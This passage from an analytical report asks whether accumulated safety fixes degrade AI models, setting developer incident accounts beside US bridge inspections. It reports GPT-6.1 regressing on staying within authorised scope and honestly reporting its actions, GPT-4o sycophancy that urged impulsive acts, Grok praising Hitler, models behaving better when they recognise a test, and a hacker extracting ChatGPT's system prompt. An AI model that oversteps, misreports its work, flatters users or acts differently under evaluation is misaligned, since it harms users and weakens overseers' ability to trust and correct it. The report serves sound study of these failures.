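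*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. GPT-6 Astra had shown its most striking gain in staying within scope. Less than four weeks after its launch, OpenAI had a successor that had lost part of that gain.

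The regression fits the wear claim, but it could have other causes. For example, an agent that works longer without help has more chances to overstep, even if its safety training is intact. Testing before release also worked in this case, because the cancelled model never reached the public.

Safety rose and fell across these versions but did not steadily decline. Overstepping became more common with GPT-5.6, less common with GPT-6 and more common again with GPT-6.1. Monitoring became harder with GPT-6, but growing capability could explain that even if earlier fixes left no maintenance debt.

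### Why version comparisons cannot settle the failure claim

To test the failure claim, researchers need to know how many accumulated fixes and open gaps each system has. None of the five studies counts them, and developers do not routinely publish the numbers.

A version number is a poor measure of how many safety fixes a model has accumulated. GPT-6 Astra may have inherited most of the fixes in GPT-5.6, or it may have dropped them. A higher failure rate in GPT-6 Astra would be evidence of maintenance debt only if the model had inherited those fixes.

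Successive versions also differ in many ways at once. Gemma 3 was larger than Gemma 2 and was the first Gemma that could process images. Mitra suggests that this redesign disrupted the earlier safety training, but notes that a different mix of training data or a different training method could also explain the result. Li and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark can't be used to infer what caused a change.

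Greater capability can raise or lower a model's safety scores. A stronger model may recognize a disguised harmful request that a weaker one would answer. It may also find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, or give an attacker more useful instructions once it complies. A rising failure rate can therefore result from greater capability rather than from earlier safety fixes.

The way developers collect test cases can favour the newest model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. If a test includes only requests on which the older model failed, the older model will fail every case and the newer one will pass them all, even though they are equally safe. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real models' failures overlap.

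OpenAI built one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and another from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. It warns that older models are expected to score lower on these attacks. Half of the attacks came from a program that OpenAI did not use for training, which shows that Astra did not merely learn the training attacks, but this half also targeted older models. Astra also beat its predecessors against attackers that adapt to each model during a conversation, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

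The tests also change. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, judges and test cases have changed. The older models in a new comparison may also be later versions than those the company first tested. OpenAI has also retired two tests of hidden instructions because recent models passed nearly every case, which saves effort. But regression testing is meant to catch old problems that return, and a retired test can no longer do that.

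Cancelled models create a further gap in the evidence. Outside researchers can test only what a company releases, so a study of public GPT models would have to leave out GPT-6.1, which was cancelled. Comparing only released models is right for users, but the cancelled version is among the most informative for studying whether updates damage earlier safety training, and leaving it out makes updates look safer than they are.

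A low failure rate on a test does not necessarily mean a low failure rate in use. OpenAI deliberately chose its hardest conversations for testing and notes that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Li and colleagues say the same about their scenarios. A version that fails more often on difficult cases could fail less often in ordinary conversations. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will understate its failure rate in use.

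Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of an update. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models that other teams had built them from. The medical model failed less often in only half the pairs. On average, the medical models' failure rate was 3 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce.

If the wear claim were true, failures should have risen. The lack of a rise is only modest evidence against the claim, because many of the general models were Llama models that already failed on more than 60% of the harmful orders and had little safety left to lose. The teams behind the medical models also used different data and methods, and some may have added their own safety training.

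A developer could run a much better test by building versions of one base model with no fixes, ten fixes and fifty fixes, then giving them all the same tests and searching afresh for attacks on each. It would have to build several versions at each level with different fixes, so that a single badly designed fix could not decide the result. If the failure rate rose with the number of fixes, differences in the base model, its capability or the choice of tests could not explain the rise.

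## Developers' own accounts of updates that went wrong

Comparing versions of a model can show that it got worse, but rarely why. Developers know what they changed, and they sometimes publish an explanation when a bad update reaches users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published explanations of four such problems between April 2025 and April 2026. Each company investigated itself and decided what to disclose, and none had much reason to write about updates that went well. Their accounts can therefore show how updates fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

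Two of the problems were a quirk of style and a loss of quality rather than safety failures, but a dangerous fault could spread or escape testing in the same ways.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which can be dangerous for people in distress.

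The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

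Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can do harm in combination. In an invented example, training scores an honest reply 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each cut this lead by 2 points. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 1 point ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 1 point ahead, so training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal.

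The combination of changes may not have been needed to make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiments that removed one change at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also reported, in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If the feedback signal was enough to cause the problem on its own, a good test of that one change could have caught it.

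OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. General tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

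OpenAI had not finished a test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, which is a good example of AI safety debt. It had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so the work was known and feasible.

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by editing the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing the old prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI later confirmed the old instruction had not caused the flattery, and that the edit was a temporary workaround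 that reduced it.

Rolling back the April changes did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Leaving part of a known problem in place to keep those gains is close to what engineers mean by deferring maintenance.

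The delay exposed users to harm. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The cases span several versions, so they don't measure the effect of keeping the March version.

GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Replacing the model removed much of the problem that remained after the rollback, as the rival view predicts.

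### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

A new model can also inherit a fault. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality.

For one of the options, called Nerdy, OpenAI had trained the model with a reward signal that encouraged a playful, nerdy style, without realising that the signal gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures. The company discovered this by comparing replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal tended to score replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the training datasets the company checked.

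OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had been told to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's own replies as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, and it identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

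The evidence for this explanation is better than the evidence for the GPT-4o one, because OpenAI measured both the bias in the reward and the spread of the goblin habit. The clearest test would have been to train a model without the reward and see whether the habit disappeared, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

No test score fell when OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins more often, so the company had no sign of which change was responsible. It first measured the habit when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

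The cause became easier to see with GPT-5.4, when goblin mentions rose further and OpenAI split the data by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Its replies averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as those from the other personalities.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These words became less common in GPT-5.4's output. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and they appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

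OpenAI therefore only suppressed the habit in GPT-5.5. The changes to rewards and data should address the cause in models trained later. Replacing the model did not fix the defect in this case, because the new model had a worse case of it.

The delay also fits the backlog claim. If OpenAI had found the cause in November, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. By the following spring, it had to clean the training data and patch a second model as well. But OpenAI did not report how much work either repair took, and the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour that may make the next hidden habit easier to remove.

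A harmful habit could spread between versions in the same way. No one had thought to test for goblins, so OpenAI would be more likely to catch a habit that its safety tests cover. But a subtler problem, such as slightly overconfident medical advice, could be as hard to notice as a strange metaphor and do much more damage.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes.

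| Introduced | Change | Purpose | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning when a user returns after an hour or more | Faster, cheaper restarts | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour | 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limits on the length of replies | Less wordy replies | Worse coding | 20 April |

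The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third came six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. The three changes also affected different users and models. Together they looked like one broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish this from normal variation in complaints.

The same models worked normally for customers who reached them directly rather than through Anthropic's own products, though to someone who used the product throughout, this might have looked like a model wearing out. Complaints that a model is getting worse are therefore poor evidence that models wear out, unless someone has checked the settings, software and prompts around the model.

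Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the lower default, so the company restored the higher one.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but a bug caused it to delete reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

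The third change is the most relevant to safety fixes because it was a narrow instruction meant to stop one unwanted behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions.

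After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one test, a line was linked to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence by itself, since a company that runs many tests will see some scores fall by chance, and Anthropic did not report how much the scores normally vary. Chance is less likely because both models showed the same drop. Anthropic concluded that the line had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an otherwise empty prompt might have missed the problem.

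Anthropic had introduced the line to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company has since told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model, and has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Anthropic could remove the cause in each of the three cases by undoing or correcting a single change. Deleting the length limits removed one defence against wordy replies, but the company had also used training and product changes to prevent them.

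This case also offers some evidence that faults are becoming easier to find. Anthropic later asked two models to review the code that contained the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. If newer models keep getting better at this, finding old faults could take less work over time, contrary to the backlog claim. One bug is not enough to establish a trend, and the models had the advantage of reviewing code that Anthropic already knew was faulty.

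### Old instructions in Grok

The most serious failure of the four involved instructions that xAI thought it had stopped using. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him, as Jewish Insider reported.

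xAI published an explanation that week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before Grok composes a reply. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

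To find the cause, xAI experimented with the instructions and identified three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo the extremism in threads with extremist posts instead of refusing. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs repeated this explanation in a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained. She added that no one had changed the model's weights or training data.

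xAI's own account therefore supports the claim that old instructions had become active again. Another recent change may have contributed. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI's full statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, does not discuss that change or give the results of the experiments. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions mattered.

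The instructions may not be the whole cause either. None of the three lines mentioned Hitler or Jews, and a model with robust safety training should be able to match the tone of a post without praising genocide. Members of the House of Representatives asked whether the posts reflected biases in Grok's weights. xAI blamed only the surrounding code, but if a few careless instructions can make the model fail this badly, the model also has a weakness.

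xAI described thorough tests for new models. It tests the model alone, connects it to the bot and its system prompt, and then tests the whole system. It did not describe what tests the code update went through, although that update changed Grok's behaviour as much as a new model could have.

Grok had also failed in May 2025, when it denied the Holocaust after an update. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) recalls that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review. The senators asked what checks the company had actually introduced. A rule about editing prompts could easily fail to cover a software update that brings old prompts back, and if that happened, the May fix was too narrow.

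xAI's first response in July was to remove offensive posts and block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had set it off. Deleting the instructions was a better repair than adding a line against antisemitism would have been, because the old text could no longer return. It did nothing about the model's willingness to follow such text.

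The incident caused another problem a week later, even though the code behind the first failure was gone. When users asked Grok 4, xAI's newer model, for its surname, it searched the internet, where people had written a lot about the failure, and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

### Whether the failures came from accumulated fixes

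None of the four problems came from a long series of safety fixes that undermined one another. The GPT-4o update fits the wear claim best, because an ordinary product change weakened an existing restraint. The length limits in Claude Code show how a narrow fix can damage something else, as the interference claim requires, but they damaged coding quality rather than safety. Grok's retired instructions are closer to ordinary software debt, because deleting them earlier would have prevented their return.

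The companies did not report how many fixes their systems had. They also did not compare failure rates between heavily patched systems and those with fewer fixes, so the claim that more fixes lead to more failures remains untested. A new system with few fixes could also have a badly chosen reward or a caching bug.

All three companies responded by adding tests or controls. On the rival view, such responses to failures make later models safer. The results so far are mixed. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold, and in October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5%. In November, GPT-5.1 drew complaints that it was overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity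 is not the same as flattery, but the commercial pressure that favoured the sycophantic update remained.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o gives a rough clue to how common such failures are. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It withdrew one, and Altman's remark implies that at least one more was too sycophantic. Two failures in five would be a high rate, but five updates to one model are too few to generalise from, and OpenAI made them before it had a test for sycophancy.

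The published cases also overrepresent problems that users can see. Users complained about flattery, goblins, forgetful coding and Nazi slogans, but few would notice a security hole in a program or a chatbot that had started refusing to help in genuine emergencies. Counting only published failures would miss many of these problems. It would also understate how much testing catches, because it would leave out most of the faults that developers caught before release.

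## What infrastructure inspections find and miss

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which faults to look for after an update. In the United States, owners of road bridges have had to inspect them on a schedule since 1971, and federal investigators publish what inspectors found and missed before major collapses. Inspection can fail in three ways: nobody examines the weak part, an inspector examines it without noticing the defect, or the inspector reports the defect and the owner doesn't repair it. More frequent inspections may catch defects that earlier ones missed, but they don't ensure that owners repair them.

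### How a collapse led to regular inspections

The Silver Bridge opened in 1928 and carried a road over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio. On 15 December 1967 it collapsed in rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people. In *Silver Bridge Collapse and Creation of National Bridge Inspections Standards*, the American Society of Civil Engineers traces the collapse to a small crack in an eyebar, one of the linked steel bars that held up the bridge. No other part could take over that bar's load, so when it failed, the whole bridge fell.

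The country had no national inspection programme at the time. In 1968 Congress included a section on bridge inspection in a highway act, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), and the National Bridge Inspection Standards followed in 1971. At first they covered only highways in the federal-aid system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had pointed out in 1970 that most older bridges were on other roads and that these bridges were the most likely to need major repairs. Congress extended the programme in 1978.

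NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) describes how later collapses led to further rules. In 1983, part of a bridge in Connecticut fell because corrosion had pushed its supports out of place, and routine inspections had missed the problem. The FHWA then developed special inspections for fracture-critical parts, which are steel parts under tension whose failure could bring down some or all of a bridge. Three more collapses between 1985 and 1989 led to regular underwater inspections. Regulators thus often learned what to inspect from a collapse. Similarly, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy until GPT-4o had flattered its users.

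### Condition ratings and inspection intervals

Inspectors rate three main parts of a bridge from 0 to 9: the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure underneath. The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) describes the scale.

| Rating | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | Good to excellent | Minor problems at most |
| 6 | Satisfactory | Minor deterioration |
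| 5 | Fair | Main parts sound, perhaps with minor cracks or loss of material |
| 4 | Poor | Advanced deterioration or loss of material |
| 3 | Serious | Main parts seriously affected, local failures possible |
| 2 | Critical | Closure may be necessary without close monitoring |
| 1 | Imminent failure | Closed, but repairs may allow light use |
| 0 | Failed | Out of service and beyond repair |

A bridge's lowest rating determines its overall category, and a rating of 4 or less makes the bridge poor. About 7% of US bridges are rated poor, which doesn't by itself mean they are unsafe. The ratings compare a bridge with its condition when new, so a part that was too weak from the start can still get a good rating.

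Bridges normally get a routine inspection at least every 24 months. Fracture-critical parts need a hands-on inspection, within arm's length, at the same interval. A poor rating can shorten the interval, and Pennsylvania requires yearly inspections for some bridges rated 4. A 2022 revision of the national standards lets states lengthen the interval if they use specified methods for assessing risk.

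A hypothetical state with 1,000 bridges that inspects each one every two years carries out 500 inspections a year. If it based the interval on risk, it could inspect the 400 soundest bridges every four years and the 200 worst every year, keep the other 400 on the two-year schedule, and still carry out 500 inspections a year. This works only if the state can reliably tell which bridges are worst.

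### How much inspectors disagree and miss

FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) describes the first comprehensive test of these inspections. Researchers had 49 inspectors from 25 states examine the same bridges with the same instructions and tools. Each main part of a bridge received four or five different ratings on average. The researchers estimated that 68% of ratings fall within one point of a part's average and 95% within two, so inspectors would usually rate a part that averages 5 between 3 (serious) and 7 (good).

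These differences can affect how soon someone looks at the bridge again. The ratings roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that about three in ten inspectors would give a 5 or higher to a part whose average rating is 4. In Pennsylvania, a 5 instead of a 4 could mean an inspection every two years rather than every year.

The inspectors also tended to avoid the ends of the scale, rating parts in good condition lower than the researchers' reference rating and parts in poor condition higher. Averaging several inspectors' ratings would reduce random disagreement but would not correct this tendency to overrate bad parts.

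Inspectors did even worse at finding small cracks. In one in-depth inspection, they made more than 300 checks of welded details that showed signs of cracking, and correctly identified the problem in only 12 of them, or about 4%. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 identifications. On another bridge, only 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack that the researchers had planted. Regular inspections might therefore not have saved the Silver Bridge.

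About 40% of inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory inspection. How well inspectors found defects also appeared to depend on how comfortable they were with heights and whether they used a flashlight. In a separate survey of states, only two said their inspectors had had eye tests. Inspectors who found few defects on one bridge also tended to find few on others, so sending a second inspector would probably reveal more new defects than sending the first one back.

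Visual inspection may have improved since 2001, and the FHWA results may not apply everywhere. When the University Transportation Research Center was planning a similar study in New York, it called the FHWA data the only measure of inspectors' reliability then available, but cautioned that the results might not hold there because the state had a robust inspection programme. Still, some of the same errors persisted in the inspections of Fern Hollow Bridge, which continued until 2021.

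### Fern Hollow: years of warnings without repairs

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell into a park on 28 January 2022, with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Nobody died, but at least four people were hurt. The NTSB found that the collapse began when a corroded steel plate failed near the foot of one of the bridge's four legs. Much of the plate had corroded to about an eighth of its original thickness.

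The bridge was made of a type of steel that normally forms a protective layer of rust. Clogged drains let water and debris collect on the legs, which kept this layer from forming. From 2005 on, all but one of the routine inspection reports recommended cleaning the drains, but the NTSB found evidence of only one cleaning. In the leg that later failed, inspectors recorded a hole of 5 by 10 centimetres in 2005 and one of 28 by 28 centimetres in 2013. From 2007, they repeatedly recommended repairing the legs within 24 months. Pittsburgh, which owned the bridge, never made the repairs.

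More inspections didn't change this. Inspectors examined the bridge 14 times between 2005 and 2021, and at least once a year from 2014.

Which repairs the city made depended on a priority code that ran from 0 (act within seven days) to 5 (routine). Over those 16 years, inspectors gave a 0 to four problems, and the city dealt with all of them: two with weight-limit signs, one with a corroded light pole and one with a rusted brace. Inspectors gave the holes in the legs a 2. The state's tracking system produced reports only on codes 0 and 1, so the holes were left out and the legs went on rusting.

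The owner failed to act on the leg repairs, but their low priority was partly the fault of the inspectors, who didn't see how dangerous the holes in the legs were. The inspectors' plan of the bridge didn't mark the legs as fracture-critical, because the engineer who signed it thought the legs were only under compression. The state's coding manual gave holes in fracture-critical girders as an example of a code 0 problem. The NTSB concluded that if the plan had been right, the leg repairs would probably have been coded 0 and prompted action within a week.

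The inspectors also rated the superstructure 4 from 2011 on. The FHWA later judged that a 3 or a 2 would have been more appropriate. This fits the 2001 study, in which inspectors tended to overrate bad parts. In 2014, engineers recalculated how much weight the bridge could carry. They assumed the asphalt was about half as thick as it was, overestimated how well the legs were braced, and treated the missing steel as if it were spread over each leg's whole length, which hid the weakest spots. A correct calculation would have led the city to close the bridge.

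Federal oversight didn't prevent the collapse either. The FHWA checks each state's inspection programme every year, and from April 2017 to March 2021 it rated the quality of Pennsylvania's inspections as compliant or substantially compliant.

Fern Hollow is a clear case of deferred maintenance causing a failure, and it is also relevant to the register of open safety gaps that Wallich and Douglas want AI developers to keep. Pennsylvania already had a list of the repairs its bridges needed, but no way to make sure that someone followed up on the lower-priority ones or noticed when a priority was wrong.

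The city didn't dispute the findings. It acknowledged poor record keeping and set up a programme to track bridge maintenance, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *NTSB cites Pittsburgh, state, federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024). Pennsylvania now requires an independent engineer to review the inspection report of any bridge with a main part rated 4 or lower. Before the collapse, the threshold was 3, so Fern Hollow's overly high rating also exempted it from this review.

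### I-35W: a design error outside the inspections

On 1 August 2007, the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed into the Mississippi River, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The failure began at the gusset plates, flat pieces of steel that join the beams of a truss. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design firm had made some of these plates far too thin in the 1960s because it had not done all the necessary calculations. State and federal reviewers missed the error when they approved the design.

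The thin plates held for 40 years while the load on them grew. The NTSB broke down the load on the day of the collapse for one of the beams at the joint where it began. The bridge's original weight accounted for 73%. A thicker deck, added in 1977, contributed 13%, and heavier barriers, added in 1998, another 5%. Repaving materials, vehicles and equipment contributed 11%, because workers had concentrated them near that joint. Properly designed plates would have carried all of this safely.

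Minnesota inspected the bridge every year, twice as often as the standards required. From 1991 the superstructure had a rating of 4, for problems that included rust, poor welds and bearings that barely moved. None of these problems contributed to the collapse, so a list of the bridge's known defects would not have shown how it would fail.

Beyond routine inspections, the state had also hired a university and an engineering company to study whether the steel might crack from repeated loading, and it had set aside $1.5 million for reinforcement. Both studies were careful, but neither checked the design of the gusset plates. The university left the plates out of its computer models, and the company assumed that the plates' designers had followed the rules.

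Yet photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that several gusset plates at the critical joints had bent by about 1 to 2.5 centimetres. A state inspection engineer had noticed the bending and discussed it with a colleague. He concluded that it dated from the bridge's construction, partly because he had learned in training that gusset plates were much stronger than necessary. He didn't record the bending, and later explained that inspections were for finding deterioration: "We do not note or describe construction or design problems."

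The inspections were not meant to find the error in the gusset plates, but a calculation could have found it. Engineers reassessed how much weight the bridge could carry after the 1977 changes and again in the 1990s, but the official guidance included no instruction to check the gusset plates. The commonly used software left them out too, probably because engineers assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined. The NTSB concluded that including the plates would have given engineers several chances to discover the error.

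The collapse also shows that a system can become more dangerous even if the part that fails has not decayed. The plates were too thin from the beginning, and later changes to the bridge used up the remaining safety margin. An AI model could have a similar problem if its developer gives it new tools that make an old weakness more harmful. Regression testing would miss this if the old tests never covered that weakness.

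### Whether more frequent inspections prevent failures

A simple formula shows when extra inspections should help:

chance of preventing the failure = a × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Here n is the number of inspections between when a defect becomes visible and when it causes a failure, p is the chance that any one inspection finds the defect, and a is the chance that the owner then repairs it in time. The table assumes that the defect takes four years to cause a failure, which allows two inspections at the standard interval and four at a yearly interval. The 4% comes from the FHWA's test with cracked welds, and the other values are invented.

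| Chance that one inspection finds the defect | Chance that the owner repairs it in time | Failures prevented with inspections every 24 months | Failures prevented with inspections every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| 4% | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of inspections prevents many more failures in the first row, but hardly any more if the owner seldom acts, and none if the inspections don't cover the defect. The formula may overstate the gains in the first two rows because it treats every inspection as an independent chance to find the defect. In the FHWA's test, only a few inspectors found any defects.

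Some defects also need a different inspection method. NTSB investigators found much more corrosion on some of the I-35W bridge's gusset plates than inspectors had recorded, although the corrosion didn't cause the collapse. They concluded that visual inspections alone can't always detect or measure such corrosion, "regardless of their frequency", and recommended tools that can measure corrosion inspectors can't see.

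The two collapses don't show that frequent inspections are useless, since the NTSB reports cover only bridges that fell, not bridges that stayed up because an inspector found a problem in time. Inspectors did find cracks in I-35W, and the state repaired them and checked the repairs every six months for a time. The number of collapses such work prevents is unknown.

Simply comparing bridge failure rates across inspection intervals would be misleading, since owners usually inspect their worst bridges most often. Frequently inspected bridges could fail more often than others even if the inspections prevented many failures. Comparisons of heavily patched AI systems with others have the same problem.

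The 2022 rule could make a fairer comparison possible. If some states lengthen their inspection intervals and others don't, researchers could compare bridges of similar age, design and condition in both groups. Collapses are probably too rare to compare, so researchers would have to count serious defects that inspectors found late. They would also need to give both groups the same thorough final inspection, because states that inspect less often will otherwise record fewer of the defects they have.

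## How maintenance backlogs grow and whether they raise failure rates

Inspectors told Pittsburgh for years that the legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge needed repair, and the city never did the work. Governments in the United States and Britain have postponed repairs on a far larger scale. Several agencies estimate the cost of the overdue work, and three of the best-known estimates have at least doubled in about a decade. Part of that growth comes from inflation and changes in counting methods, and a higher estimate does not by itself mean that buildings fail more often.

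### How owners count a backlog

To estimate a maintenance backlog, an owner surveys its buildings, lists the overdue work and prices it. Each step can change the total even when the condition of the buildings hasn't changed. Suppose a school has 20 rotten windows that cost £1,000 each to replace, so its backlog is £20,000. Window prices then rise by 10%, which increases the backlog to £22,000. The owner adds 35% for design and management, bringing it to £29,700. A surveyor then notices a boiler fault that has been there for years and would cost £5,000 to repair. The backlog is now £34,700, almost three-quarters higher than the original figure.

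National totals can also combine different definitions and old data. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining public service facilities* (2025) put the backlog for the UK government's hospitals, schools, prisons, military bases and other service buildings at £49 billion or more. The figure is meant to exclude future work, but departments count differently. The Ministry of Defence includes everything its buildings will need over the next ten years, while the British Library includes only critical and urgent problems. The figure for schools comes from surveys made between 2017 and 2019. The auditors converted it to newer prices but did not adjust it for repairs or decay since the surveys.

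Earlier government estimates were £14.8 billion in January 2019 and £34.9 billion in March 2022. The National Audit Office warns that these are not comparable. The 2022 estimate left out nearly all defence property, which now accounts for £15.3 billion of the total. That is more than the whole increase since 2022, so most of the increase could come from including the Ministry of Defence's property.

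The total may also be too low. In 2022-23 the Cabinet Office had condition data for only 64% of the buildings it reports on, and it feared that the rest were in the worst condition.

Similarly, better tests could double an AI company's list of open safety gaps in a week without any change to the model.

### Federal buildings and English hospitals

The broadest American figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reports that the maintenance backlog for military and civilian federal buildings grew from $171 billion in fiscal year 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. Construction prices rose by about 42% over the same years, according to the price index that congressional researchers use for the national parks. If GAO's figures aren't adjusted for inflation, rising prices account for about $72 billion of the $199 billion increase, and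 the backlog grew by about half after inflation.

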